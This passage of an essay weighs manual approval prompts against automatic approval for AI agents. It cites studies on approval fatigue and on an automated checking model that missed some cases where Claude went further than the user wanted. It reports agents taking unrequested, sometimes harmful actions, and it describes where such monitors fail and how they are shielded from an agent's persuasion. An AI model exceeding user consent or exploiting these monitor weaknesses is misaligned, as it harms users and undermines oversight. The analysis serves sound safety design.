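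Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, it found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode. If people keep manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm even if the approval prompts helped.

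Some security commentators had already lost confidence in the prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* argues that with approval rates like these, human approval is no longer a meaningful control.

Critics of automatic approval worry that the check will make the same mistakes as the agent. In the version Anthropic described in its engineering post, the check is itself a Claude model. Anthropic addresses this concern by giving the model the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's reasoning or the contents of web pages. This keeps hostile text on a page from reaching the model directly and prevents the agent from persuading it to approve an action.

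This addresses one shared weakness, but both models can still misjudge what the user has consented to. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented to it. Similarly, a browser agent told to "sort out my inbox" could wrongly assume that it may delete messages, and a second model reading the same vague request could easily agree.

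The experiment with the testers gives rough evidence that people rarely catch what the software misses. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and people blocked only six of those, or 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943, so a tired user is a poor backup for an automated check.

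Anthropic's engineering post says that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and that it shouldn't replace careful review where the stakes are high.

The other worry is that people stop watching once software takes over, though there's little direct evidence on this. Experienced users interrupt more often, which suggests that they keep watching, but it doesn't show that they were watching for dangerous actions. In Yan's experiment, the model passed all seven unrequested actions to the user, and people still approved 46% of them. An automated check that only asks the user to decide therefore still depends on the judgment of the tired people it was supposed to help. Claude's auto mode avoids part of this problem because it can block an action without asking.

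I think automatic approval is better for someone who would otherwise click through dozens of prompts, which seems to describe most people in these studies. Manual approval is better for a short task involving money or a main email account, where a person can realistically read five requests properly. The vendor that sells automatic approval published the numbers in its favor, which come from coding. In Yan's experiment on everyday tasks, people with model review blocked no more unrequested actions than people who decided on every action themselves.

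### Designs the evidence supports

The evidence best supports showing fewer prompts at better moments. The testers' falling block rate shows the harm of asking too often, and the contrast between rejected plans and rejected commands suggests that people engage more when a question covers the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues also cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirmations at intermediate points to a single one at the end, though this preference doesn't show that intermediate confirmations protect people better. By this standard, the plan in Claude's classic side panel, which listed websites, was a good design, and it's a pity that the newer panel dropped it.

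Cutting the number of prompts isn't enough by itself. Participants in Yan's study who wrote rules saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but they also blocked less. Every private-data request in that simulation was unnecessary, so a "never" rule for private data would have blocked them all without interfering with the tasks, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Yan suggests showing people examples of the decisions an "ask" rule will leave to them before they choose it. Similarly, a browser could ask during setup which accounts the agent should never open. This evidence comes from one simulation, in which "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

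The argument for expiring grants is good, but there is almost no direct evidence for them. Salerno and colleagues conclude that products shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. The finding that people's choices depend on context supports the same conclusion. No published study appears to compare expiring and permanent grants for an AI agent. Expiry also creates more prompts, which could undo the benefit. Grants would probably work best if they ended with the task, so that the next request comes when the user is starting a new task and thinking about what it needs.

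Narrower approvals could reduce that conflict. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested an interface that reuses an approval only within set limits. Each of the 16 participants tried both this interface and another one. The study was enough to find usability problems, but not to show that people are safer over months of use.

Letting software predict each user's answer is the approach least ready for use. The model built by Wu and colleagues matched people's choices 85.1% of the time, so it got about one decision in seven wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for sharing a clothing size with a shop, but it is too high for opening a mailbox.
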